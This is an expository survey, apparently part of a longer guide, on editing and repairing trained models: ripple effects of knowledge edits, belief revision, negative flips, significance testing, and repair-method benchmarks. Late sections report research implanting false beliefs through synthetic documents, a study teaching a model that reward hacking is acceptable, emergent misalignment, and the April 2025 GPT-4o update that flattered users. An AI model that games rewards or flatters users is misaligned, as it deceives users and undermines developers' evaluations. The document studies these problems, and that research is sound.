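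Comparing methods is difficult too, because Cohen and colleagues count only edits that worked and questions that rely on facts the model had already learned. A wrong answer about Nicholas's profession isn't evidence against an edit if the model never had that information. But this filter leaves each model with a different set of questions. On recent facts, 29% of the questions remained for GPT-2 XL and 55% for GPT-3. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same test to models that generate text by filling in blanks. Its scores are based on 18 to 99 of the 100 edits, depending on the condition, so comparing them directly is unreliable.

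Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA and found that the edited model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of them. It declined to answer in 45%, for instance by writing "unknown", and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in the remaining 34.5%. An accuracy score counts both refusals and new errors as failures, although a refusal would be safer for a patient.

RippleEdits covers a small part of what an edit can affect. Its questions have at most two hops, and each test involves a single edit. It also tests only facts close to the edited one. For instance, it would not check Cohen and colleagues' example that changing the capital of France should leave the population of Poland unchanged.

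MQuAKE, a test set that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, has longer chains, with questions of two to four hops. In an example from *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model must then give the citizenship of the book's author. On the part of MQuAKE with false edits, Vicuna-7B's accuracy was 12.2% with ROME and 20.6% with an "Imagine that" prompt. Zhao and colleagues raised the prompt's accuracy to 87.3% by adding worked examples that break similar questions into steps. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, which probably helped, but the size of the gain suggests that the plain prompt often failed because the model skipped the intermediate steps.

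### One phrase with two opposite meanings

Some researchers use "ripple effect" for changes that should not happen. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) define it as a side effect on a model's memory of other facts, and they want editing methods to eliminate it. They report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead treat the ripple effect as desirable and try to amplify it.

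The two meanings of "ripple effect" can rank the same models in opposite order. Suppose an edit moves Messi to another team, and a tester checks ten other facts about him. Four should change, including his league and country of residence, and six should not, including his birthplace. Model A changes none of the ten, while model B changes exactly the right four. By Cohen and colleagues' definition, A has produced 0% of the ripple effect and B has produced all of it. By the other definition, A is flawless and B has a ripple effect on 40% of the facts. Wang and colleagues' formula penalizes B because it compares the model before and after the edit on the original facts, as if all of them should stay the same.

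It is clearer to keep "ripple effect" for changes that ought to follow and to count the rest as collateral damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, do something similar by reporting two rates:

positive ripple rate = share of the facts that should change for which the edited model gives the correct new answer

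negative ripple rate = share of the facts that should stay for which a correct answer has become wrong

Five editing methods on the model GPT-J made an average of 62.5% of the required changes correctly (the positive rate) and broke an average of 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same (the negative rate). These rates don't have to rise together. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits, had both the highest positive rate (68.2%) and the lowest negative rate (54.5%).

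### Why changes spread unevenly

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that a change spreads between facts when the model stores them in similar places. To compare the storage of two facts, they use gradients. The gradient of a fact is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the probability of the correct answer rises as that weight increases. If g(x) and g(y) are the gradients of facts x and y, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

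GradSim(x, y) = g(x)·g(y) / (|g(x)| × |g(y)|)

The product g(x)·g(y) multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. GradSim is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

GradSim might matter because an edit that adds s × g(x) to the weights, where s is a small number, changes the probability of the answer to y by approximately s × g(x)·g(y). The answer to y therefore becomes more or less likely along with the answer to x when GradSim is high, but its probability hardly changes when GradSim is near zero, even if y follows logically from x. ROME and MEMIT calculate their weight changes differently, so this argument is only a rough guide for them.

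Qin and colleagues tested the idea with both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. The correlation between GradSim and success on questions that needed a new answer reached 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They found no significant correlation for preservation and relation specificity, and took this as a sign that GradSim is specific to true ripple effects. But if shared storage determines what an edit changes, it should also help predict which facts the edit damages, so this result counts somewhat against their explanation. They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

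The pattern does fit some odd failures. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, a model asked what language he speaks may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The edit's gradient was more similar to the gradient for "Syria" than to the one for "Arabic". In a bilingual model, edits made in English or Chinese carried over poorly to the other language, and GradSim in those cases was mostly near zero. The negation failures described earlier have high GradSim, because the model stores "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" in much the same place. A high GradSim therefore predicts that an answer will change, but not whether the new answer will be correct.

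Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, retested GradSim on unintended changes. They paired 1,000 edited facts with facts that nobody had edited, and measured how much the model's output changed on the unedited ones. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation with GradSim ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. Another measure, which compares the model's internal activity on the two facts at a single layer before any editing, needs less computation and did better, at 0.70 to 0.92. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations, but this applied to both measures. Developers could use such a measure to decide which of thousands of unrelated facts to retest after a fix.

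### An answer key that the edit does not supply

All of these scores assume that somebody knows which answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often nobody does. Editing a model resembles belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should absorb new information, and philosophers have no agreed solution to it. The argument can be set out in five steps:

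1. To score the consequences of an edit, a tester needs an answer key with the right answer to each related question.
2. A new fact often conflicts with several old beliefs taken together, and giving up any one of them would remove the conflict.
3. Logic does not determine which belief should go. That depends on how probable each belief was and on other background beliefs.
4. An editing request contains only the new fact, without a source or evidence, and testers rarely know the model's background beliefs.
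5. The request therefore does not determine the answer key.

Suppose a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from a third country. The new fact doesn't determine what probability the edited model should assign to Obama being American. The consequences of more extreme edits are even harder to determine. If a model is edited to say that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also say that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told everyone it was rock.

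Hase and colleagues support the third step with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is very slight evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last unseen object, and every raven so far was black, the claim is proved. Two people with different beliefs about the number of objects in the world can therefore see the same apple and rationally draw different conclusions.

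RippleEdits has the same problem. One of its rules is that a person's mother is also the mother of that person's siblings. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's sibling, the rule could change either man's mother, or they could be half-brothers with different mothers. Cohen and colleagues expect Prince's mother to stay the same, which is sensible but not required by the edit.

Developers mostly want to correct real mistakes, and then the facts determine which related answers are correct. The problem is therefore more serious for test sets full of falsehoods than for the grapefruit fix. But this doesn't refute the fourth step, because the same mistake can have different causes. If the assistant didn't associate grapefruit with blocking CYP3A4, it is probably also wrong about combining grapefruit with other drugs that the enzyme breaks down. Or it may have missed that CYP3A4 breaks down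 simvastatin, and then it is probably wrong about combining simvastatin with other substances that block the enzyme. A pharmacologist can write the correct answers for both cases, but the sentence "grapefruit is unsafe with simvastatin" doesn't show which belief to repair. Missing the related corrections is therefore not a fault in an editing method that receives only this sentence.

To obtain an answer key that nobody could dispute, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata entries, in which some properties depend on others. Where people studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained a small language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same data. It calculates the probability of each occupation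 as follows:

P(occupation) = sum over all universities of P(occupation given the university) × P(the person attended it)

In one edit, the writer Grace Stone Coates becomes a graduate of San Salvador University. An ideal reasoner would then change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited language model gave the new university but not the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed an answer that depends on the edited fact, the model gave the right new answer in 1% of cases. Before the edits, its answers had matched the ideal reasoner's on 97% of the same questions.

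The experiment used one editing method, a very limited form of fine-tuning, on a model with only 83 million weights. That model's probabilities for logically related sentences were inconsistent even before editing, so the method isn't responsible for every failure. The ideal reasoner's conclusions also suit its artificial world better than the real one. A person who had often read that Coates was a producer wouldn't normally conclude that she was a politician after learning that she had attended a different university. Hase and colleagues could determine the right answer only because they had chosen the background assumptions.

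### Edits that spread further

Newer methods get more of an edit's consequences right, mostly by including them in training. MEND trains a second network to make edits that carry over to paraphrases. PropMEND, by Liu, Durrett and Choi, builds on MEND by training that network so that the edited model can answer questions about the edit's consequences.

On RippleEdits questions whose answer isn't in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, compared with 12.7% for the best other editing method. Putting the new fact in the prompt, the simplest method, also scored 22.4%. Some of PropMEND's gain may not come from the edits. On questions whose answers should stay the same and don't appear in the edit, PropMEND scored 35.4% and the unedited model scored 27.7%, which suggests that the training also made the model better at this type of question.

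Many of the RippleEdits questions concern obscure facts that a small model never learned, so Liu, Durrett and Choi wrote a second test about invented people and well-known places. For example, a model taught that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States must name the currency of his country of birth. A model edited with PropMEND answered 64.0% of these questions correctly when they resembled PropMEND's training questions, but only 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar material.

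Before editing a model, Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, uses logical rules to generate related facts that should change, collects others that should stay the same, and plans the edit around both groups. On Llama 3, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 53.8% and 36.1% for ROME. The comparison is fair because ROME received the same lists of related facts. But these scores partly measure how well a program can list the consequences beforehand, rather than how well a model can work them out from one new fact.

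Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, go furthest in this direction. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, which starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the new fact is true. A language model writes some 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them along with ordinary web text. The description also settles some questions that a bare fact leaves open. If the new fact were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the description could specify whether a year on Earth would still have the same length.

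Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the model applied them in distantly related tasks. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating the bakery's maintenance budget. Models fine-tuned on documents about a false fact usually applied it in such tasks, unless it was blatantly absurd. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-rewrite method, did not, even though the researchers had broken the whole description of the fact into single-sentence edits. Prompted models applied the facts well but often abandoned them when challenged. Because the fine-tuning documents also cover implications of each fact, some of the apparent inferences may repeat what the model read in training.

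Each new set of facts needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked place in the prompt. They then put facts there that the model had never seen. On simple questions, the original model used the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of answers, compared with 86% after training on ten thousand facts. Much of that rise came from the trained model no longer mentioning the prompt, because the original model often used the fact but said where it came from. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the trained model applied most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained separately on each fact, but it abandoned them more easily when a user pushed back.

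Developers can therefore make a new fact influence answers to distantly related questions by describing its consequences at length or keeping the fact in the prompt. Getting a model to infer these consequences from a single edited sentence remains a largely unsolved problem.

### When the flaw is a behaviour

Flattery can't be written as a subject, relation and object, as many facts can, and no database lists its consequences. Suppose an assistant praises weak essays, and its developers train it to assess them fairly. To be consistent, if it now describes an essay as weak, it shouldn't give the essay top marks or advise the student to submit it for a prize. It might also need to stop agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic or playing down bugs in a user's code, but only if the developers defined flattery as a general tendency. Otherwise, these are separate flaws rather than consequences of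 the fix.

The missing answer key is a bigger problem for behavior than for facts, because no observation of the world can settle how an assistant should act. Developers can decide whether it should still tell a nervous speaker that the talk will go well only by applying a standard of conduct, and different developers will write different standards. They can at least score the changes that follow from consistency separately from those that follow only if the flaw is defined broadly.

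Slocum and colleagues tested only beliefs about facts, and they name beliefs about how to act as an open problem. A later experiment, reported in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), connects the two. It concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Training that encourages reward hacking can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model that treats such loopholes as acceptable might not generalize from hacking to other misconduct. To test this, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. The implanted belief did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. The documents may have left only a shallow belief, as the title suggests,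 or misbehaviour may spread in a way that a belief about hacking doesn't affect.

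## Loss of ability on unrelated tasks

After a fix, an assistant can answer correctly about grapefruit and plan the right meals but be worse at arithmetic or translation. Developers usually check for such damage by comparing scores on standard benchmarks before and after the fix. This comparison misses a lot because new correct answers can cancel out new mistakes, as they do in drawdown, and because a small loss is hard to distinguish from chance.

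### Three measures of damage

Suppose developers put the same N questions to the original model f and the fixed model f′. Some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Let b be the number of broken answers and c the number of corrected ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (c − b) / N

negative flip rate = b / N

If a test has 2,000 questions, and 90 answers change from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the negative flip rate is 90/2,000, or 4.5%. If f answered 1,600 of the questions correctly, f′ gets about one in eighteen of those wrong.

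New mistakes, or negative flips, matter even when the average score stays the same, because people come to rely on what a model already does well. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software that starts mislabelling pictures it used to label correctly. In the same paper, two copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, both had 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet but differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences were evenly split, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

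A model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips, so the raw rate is hard to compare between models. Yan and colleagues therefore divide it by the rate one would expect if the errors of f and f′ were unrelated:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − error rate of f) × error rate of f′)

With 1,600 correct answers out of 2,000 both before and after the fix, this is 4.5% / (0.8 × 0.2), or about 28%. Yan and colleagues measured about 30% when they retrained a classifier from scratch. The hypothetical fix has therefore changed which answers the model gets wrong nearly as much as training a new model would, although accuracy is the same. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses a simpler version that divides by the error rate of f′ alone. This gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model didn't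 make, here 90 out of 400.

Accuracy and negative flips both require an answer key. Divergence doesn't, because it compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token. Let p(v) be the probability that f gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that f′ gives to it. Two common measures of divergence are:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

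total variation = ½ × sum over all tokens of |p(v) − q(v)|

Testers calculate one of these at each position in a text and average the results. Suppose f gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, and the fix reverses them. Total variation is 0.10, KL divergence is about 0.02, and the most likely answer changes. If the fix instead moves "yes" from 95% to 85%, total variation is still 0.10 and KL divergence is higher, at about 0.05, but the most likely answer stays the same.

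The difference matters to anyone interpreting a published figure. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both kinds of divergence on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The share of positions at which the preferred token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The conversion from KL divergence to that share varied about fourfold between models and texts. In maths solutions, for instance, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, which distorts the average. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Within a single model and text, KL divergence almost never ranked two copies wrongly, so developers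 can use either measure to compare two fixes to their own model.

These results come from compression, which disturbs a model's outputs much as random noise would. A fix pushes the model in a chosen direction, and Felicio warns that the near-equality needs checking for fine-tuned models. Divergence also does not show whether a change is harmful. On one maths test, two compressed copies of the same model had equal KL divergence and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction by separating capability measures, such as accuracy, from distance measures, such as divergence and the total number of flips.

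### Flips that no fix caused

Some flips occur even if nobody changes the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on about 25,000 benchmark questions with random sampling turned off. When they ran the same command again, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Using different software, a different chip, or one chip instead of eight flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of the answers. Computers round numbers during the calculation, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can vary between runs. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change the answer.

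In the imaginary test, 180 of the 2,000 answers (9%) flipped. Rounding might explain up to about a third of these flips, so the fix probably caused most of them. Developers can measure the rate of flips without the fix for their own model by running f twice before they test f′.

The number of flips is also a poor measure of lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested two versions of a Llama model that store numbers less precisely to save memory. In one, 8.7% of answers flipped and accuracy stayed level. In the other, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, because more of the flips went from right to wrong.

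Fixes tend to break answers that the model was already unsure about. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues studied Arachne, a repair method that searches for better values for a few weights suspected of causing the errors. They applied it to three image classifiers and found that the images classified correctly before the repair but incorrectly after it were mostly ones on which the original network had spread its probability over several labels. Given one image that the repair broke and one that it didn't, a simple statistical model using this and three related measures could tell which was broken about 93% of the time. The team trained and tested the statistical model on images from the same nine repairs, so it might do less well on a new repair.

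Given this finding, a negative flip can reflect a lucky guess by f between two options more than a loss of ability in f′. Testers can separate the two cases by asking each flipped question several times in slightly different words. If f gets nine out of ten versions right and f′ gets two, the fix has damaged an ability.

### How small a loss a test can detect

Suppose that after a fix, 90 answers on a 2,000-question test go from right to wrong and 60 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has dropped by 30/2,000, or 1.5 percentage points. To decide whether the drop could be due to chance, testers need the standard error of the change, which is the typical size of its random variation.

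It is tempting to treat the two accuracy scores as separate surveys and combine their errors. With accuracy near 80%, this gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the drop looks unremarkable. But both models answered the same questions, so the 1,850 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the flips. If the fix has done no net harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss:

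standard error = √(b + c) / N = √150 / 2,000 ≈ 0.6 points

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √150 ≈ 2.4

A z of 2.4 means the drop is 2.4 times its standard error. A drop at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the developers have good evidence of real damage. The same drop looked harmless when they treated the scores as independent.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of this test that looks only for losses, and they give a formula for its power, the probability of detecting a loss that really exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, their formula implies that testers need approximately this many questions:

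N ≈ 6.2 × (share of answers that flip) / (loss in accuracy)²

If 7.5% of answers flip, as in the example, it takes about 2,000 questions to detect a loss of 1.5 points and more than 18,000 to detect a loss of half a point. With only 2,000 questions, testers would miss the half-point loss about four times out of five. A fix that changes fewer answers can be checked with fewer questions. At a flip rate of 2%, about 5,000 are enough to detect the half-point loss. In their experiments, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of 0.3 points with about 20,000 questions.

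Testers can save effort by removing questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues identified these by running the model ten times, with a little randomness in its answers, on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Dropping them nearly halved the test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that one damaged version showed on the full set. The shortened test is unsuitable for reporting a model's accuracy, since it leaves out the easiest and hardest questions, but it detects a loss almost as well as the full test.

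Pooling the questions from several benchmarks is the best way to find a small loss that affects all of them. But if a fix ruins only translation, thousands of unaffected maths and law questions can hide the loss. Kübler and colleagues suggest also taking the benchmark with the most significant drop and calculating how often chance alone would produce a drop that significant on at least one benchmark. This calculation is necessary because someone who tests twenty abilities separately at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the fix is harmless.

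### Finding no loss and ruling one out

Developers often report that a fix caused "no significant loss". This can mean that the fix is safe or that the test was too small to detect a loss. Suppose that after a fix, 80 answers on a 2,000-question test go from right to wrong and 70 go from wrong to right. The drop is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6, so it isn't significant. But the upper end of the plausible range (the drop plus 1.645 standard errors) is about 1.5 points, so this result doesn't justify approving the fix if a one-point loss would be unacceptable.

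A harmful fix is more likely to pass a small test. With 200 questions and flips in the same proportions (8 to wrong and 7 to right), the drop is still half a point and not significant, but a loss of 3.7 points is now plausible.

Medical researchers deal with this problem through non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than the standard one by no more than a set margin. Developers can do the same for a fix:

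1. Before testing, choose the largest loss that would be acceptable, such as one point.
2. Measure the change in accuracy and its standard error.
3. Approve the fix only if the upper limit for the loss is below the margin.

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same fix. Suppose the developers use 20,000 questions, of which 800 flip to wrong and 700 flip to right. The drop is still 0.5 points, but the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the loss is statistically significant (z = 2.6). The upper limit is about 0.8 points, which means the loss is also smaller than one point. The developers have found real damage and can reasonably decide to accept it. With 2,000 questions, they had found no significant loss but couldn't rule out an unacceptable one.

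Developers have to choose the margin, the largest drop in accuracy they will accept, on practical grounds because statistics can't determine it. A one-point drop might matter on questions about drug doses but not on a trivia test. A single margin for average accuracy would treat these drops the same, so developers should set separate margins for the abilities that matter most.

### Sixteen methods on five image datasets

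Researchers who invent a repair method usually test it on their own choice of data, which makes methods hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods under the same conditions. It used five image datasets, each with its own network, ranging from an 8-layer network that reads handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet. Some earlier studies had used test images to make the fix, so the team used separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test. They repeated each experiment three times.

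Six methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two change a chosen layer or add a patch, and eight adjust individual neurons. The repair rate is the share of the original network's mistakes on the test images that the repaired network corrects, so it measures generalization. Changes in accuracy are relative to the original network's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 51% counts as +2%.

| What the method changes | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
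|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Single layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Individual neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

On average, the whole-network methods corrected the most mistakes and were the only group that didn't reduce accuracy, but they also had the most negative flips. The figures are related by a simple equation:

change in accuracy in points = repair rate × original error rate − negative flip rate

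The digit reader got only 2.1% of its images wrong. Correcting a tenth of those mistakes would raise accuracy by 0.21 percentage points, but causing new errors on 11 of the 5,000 test images would cancel that gain. The more accurate a network is, the fewer correct answers a fix can break before overall accuracy falls.

You et al. found that only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 involved whole-network methods.

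The 63 combinations leave out some of the worst results. Sixteen methods and five datasets make 80 combinations. In 12 of the 17 missing ones, the method crashed or couldn't work with that network or dataset. In the other five, all involving whole-network methods, the method ran but lowered accuracy by more than 10%, and You and colleagues marked the result as "corrupted" instead of giving a score. If these five are counted as failures, whole-network methods still succeeded more often, in 10 of 30 combinations compared with one of 38 for the other methods. But with the five included, their average change in accuracy would no longer be positive.

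A gain in overall accuracy can hide new errors that a fix introduces. HUDD, a whole-network method, groups the network's mistakes, picks typical examples from each group and retrains on similar images. On CIFAR10S, a set of small colour and greyscale photographs, it raised accuracy from 65.54% by about 3.3 points, a relative gain of about 5%. But the retrained network misclassified 6.59% of the test images after previously getting them right, so on 10,000 test images, the fix broke about 660 and corrected about 990.

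Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections are easier to make, produced a result similar to the imaginary fix with 90 flips each way. Accuracy on CIFAR10S was about 65.5% before and after, but 12.45% of the images flipped from right to wrong. A developer who compared only the two accuracy scores would have missed these flips.

Methods that introduced few new errors often failed to fix many existing ones. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to neurons and keeps the useful ones, caused almost no negative flips, but its repair rate was zero on four of the five datasets. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes on images altered to resemble the network's mistakes, was a better compromise, with an average negative flip rate of 0.48%. You and colleagues also tried combining the predictions of the original and repaired networks. In the example they describe, this reduced negative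 flips and kept accuracy fairly high, but every image has to go through two networks.

Changing the training loss can also reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalized the new classifier for departing from the old one's outputs, with a larger penalty on images the old classifier got right. On ImageNet, this cut the negative flip rate between two training runs from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by only about 0.2 points. They were replacing whole models, but the same penalty could be added to a fix that uses fine-tuning.

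### A small circuit compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Language models have many more abilities to lose than image classifiers. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, were among the first to measure how model editing affects unrelated tasks. They applied four editing methods and tested the edited models on eight kinds of task, including reasoning, summarization and dialogue. Edits that corrected a fact often made the model worse at these tasks, and successive edits did more harm. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, successive edits also made the edits themselves less effective. Gu, Xu and colleagues attributed the damage to excessive changes in the weights, and reduced it by restricting each update according to how much it changed a weight relative to its original value.

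Changing fewer weights is another way to limit damage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look for a small part of the model that contributes to a group of mistakes, which they call an error circuit, and train only that part. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong, and have another language model correct each answer with as few changes as possible. Also collect questions that the model gets right.
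2. With all the weights frozen, search for rows of weights that can be switched off so that wrong answers become right and right answers stay right.
3. Let the model write several answers to each question with those rows off, and use the results to improve the selection. Then switch back on any rows that turn out not to matter.
4. Train only the remaining rows on the corrected answers.

In the main experiment, the flaw was a mixed collection of mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The circuit contained about 1.4% of the rows that the method was allowed to change. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared RESCUE with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix, built by multiplying two much thinner matrices. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent:

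| Test | Original model | After LoRA | After RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, the task under repair | 73 | 50 | 77 |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 48 | 29 | 47 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 73 | 38 | 68 |
| Average of eight other tests, including the arithmetic | 62.4 | 56.6 | 61.3 |

RESCUE preserved far more of the model's ability than LoRA, but most of LoRA's damage was in mathematics. The arithmetic test accounts for about three quarters of the fall in LoRA's average. On the other seven tests, the averages are 60.9 for the original model, 59.3 for LoRA and 60.3 for RESCUE, so the two methods differ by only one point. LoRA also lowered the score on GSM8K, the task it was supposed to improve, by 23 points. Fine-tuning on corrected maths answers doesn't normally make a model this much worse at maths. The settings may have been poor, or the model may have learned to write very short working,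 which suits easy problems but fails on longer ones.

The other results support this suspicion. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, LoRA raised GSM8K from 80% to 88%, and the average of the eight other tests rose slightly to 66.8%. RESCUE raised GSM8K to 91% and left the average unchanged at 66.6%. When the team repaired mistakes on medical questions in Llama, the average fell from 62.4% to 58.9% with LoRA and to 59.8% with RESCUE. RESCUE's drop was smaller by less than a point, and it was still noticeable.

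RESCUE's one-point drop on MATH-500, from 48% to 47%, doesn't prove that it did no harm there. If 10% of the 500 answers flipped between right and wrong, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and a real loss of more than three points would be plausible. LoRA's 19-point loss is much too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it could still be due to an unlucky training run, because the main experiments used a single random seed.

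Liu, Yu and colleagues also made five repairs in a row, each for a different kind of maths mistake. The repairs lasted well, but Llama's score on MATH-500 fell from 48% to 42%, and its average on the eight other tests fell by two points. Losses too small to detect after one fix can add up over several, so developers should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

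### Why narrow changes helped in one study and not the other

You et al. found that methods confined to a few neurons reduced accuracy more than methods that change a whole network, while Liu, Yu et al. found that confining a fix to a small circuit protected the model. These findings could differ for several reasons, and nobody has run an experiment to separate them.

Model size is the most obvious difference. The language models have 8 billion weights, and the largest image classifier has a tiny fraction of that. In a small network, each neuron probably contributes to a large share of the answers, so there may be no small part that can be changed safely. But the image results fit this idea only loosely. On ImageNet, the neuron method Arachne failed because it had little effect, correcting only 0.34% of the mistakes and breaking just 0.11% of the images.

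The flaws also differed. You and colleagues counted every image the network got wrong as part of the flaw, whatever the reason. The same small group of neurons is unlikely to cause errors on both a blurred photograph and a photograph of an unusual breed of dog. RESCUE's main experiment also repaired a mixture of mistakes, but they all came from school maths problems, so they may have had more in common. When the team repaired one type of mistake at a time, the circuits were smaller still, at 0.26% to 0.74% of the rows.

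A weak comparison would make RESCUE look better than it is. A fairer test would tune LoRA as carefully as RESCUE and give it the same examples of correct answers that RESCUE used to choose its circuit. It would also train random circuits of the same size as a control and measure the side effects. Liu, Yu and colleagues switched off randomly initialized circuits of that size and found that this corrected few mistakes, but they didn't train random circuits and measure the side effects. It is therefore unclear whether the model kept its abilities because they had found the right rows or because they had trained so few.

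Training data may matter more than any of these factors. Several of the whole-network methods that You and colleagues tested keep using the original training images. FSGMix, for example, fine-tunes on the original images plus altered copies of them, and it was one of only three methods that never lowered accuracy on any dataset. I-REPAIR, a neuron method for developers who no longer have the training data, lowered accuracy badly on four datasets. The LoRA models were also trained only on repair data. The apparent benefit of changing the whole network might therefore come from continuing to train on the original data. RESCUE fits this explanation less well because its last step also trains only on corrected answers. Limiting the number of weights that change may partly make up for the missing data.

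Researchers could separate the effects of the two factors by repairing the same flaw in the same model four times, changing either all the weights or a few, with and without original training data. They would count negative flips after each repair. Until someone does this, developers who still have some of the original data should include it in the fix, whichever weights they change.

### Damage that no test was looking for

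All of these results depend on testing the right abilities. An accuracy score, for example, would not reveal two side effects found in image classifiers. HUDD was among the best methods for accuracy, but You and colleagues found that it consistently made networks easier to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image. One of the methods that change single layers made a face classifier's treatment of racial groups 44% less equal by the measure they used.

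In a well-known example, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The update was meant as a general improvement rather than a fix for one flaw, but the developers faced the same question of whether changing a finished model had spoiled something it did well.

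*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic model update. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were positive. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial had the same weakness because it also measured what users liked.

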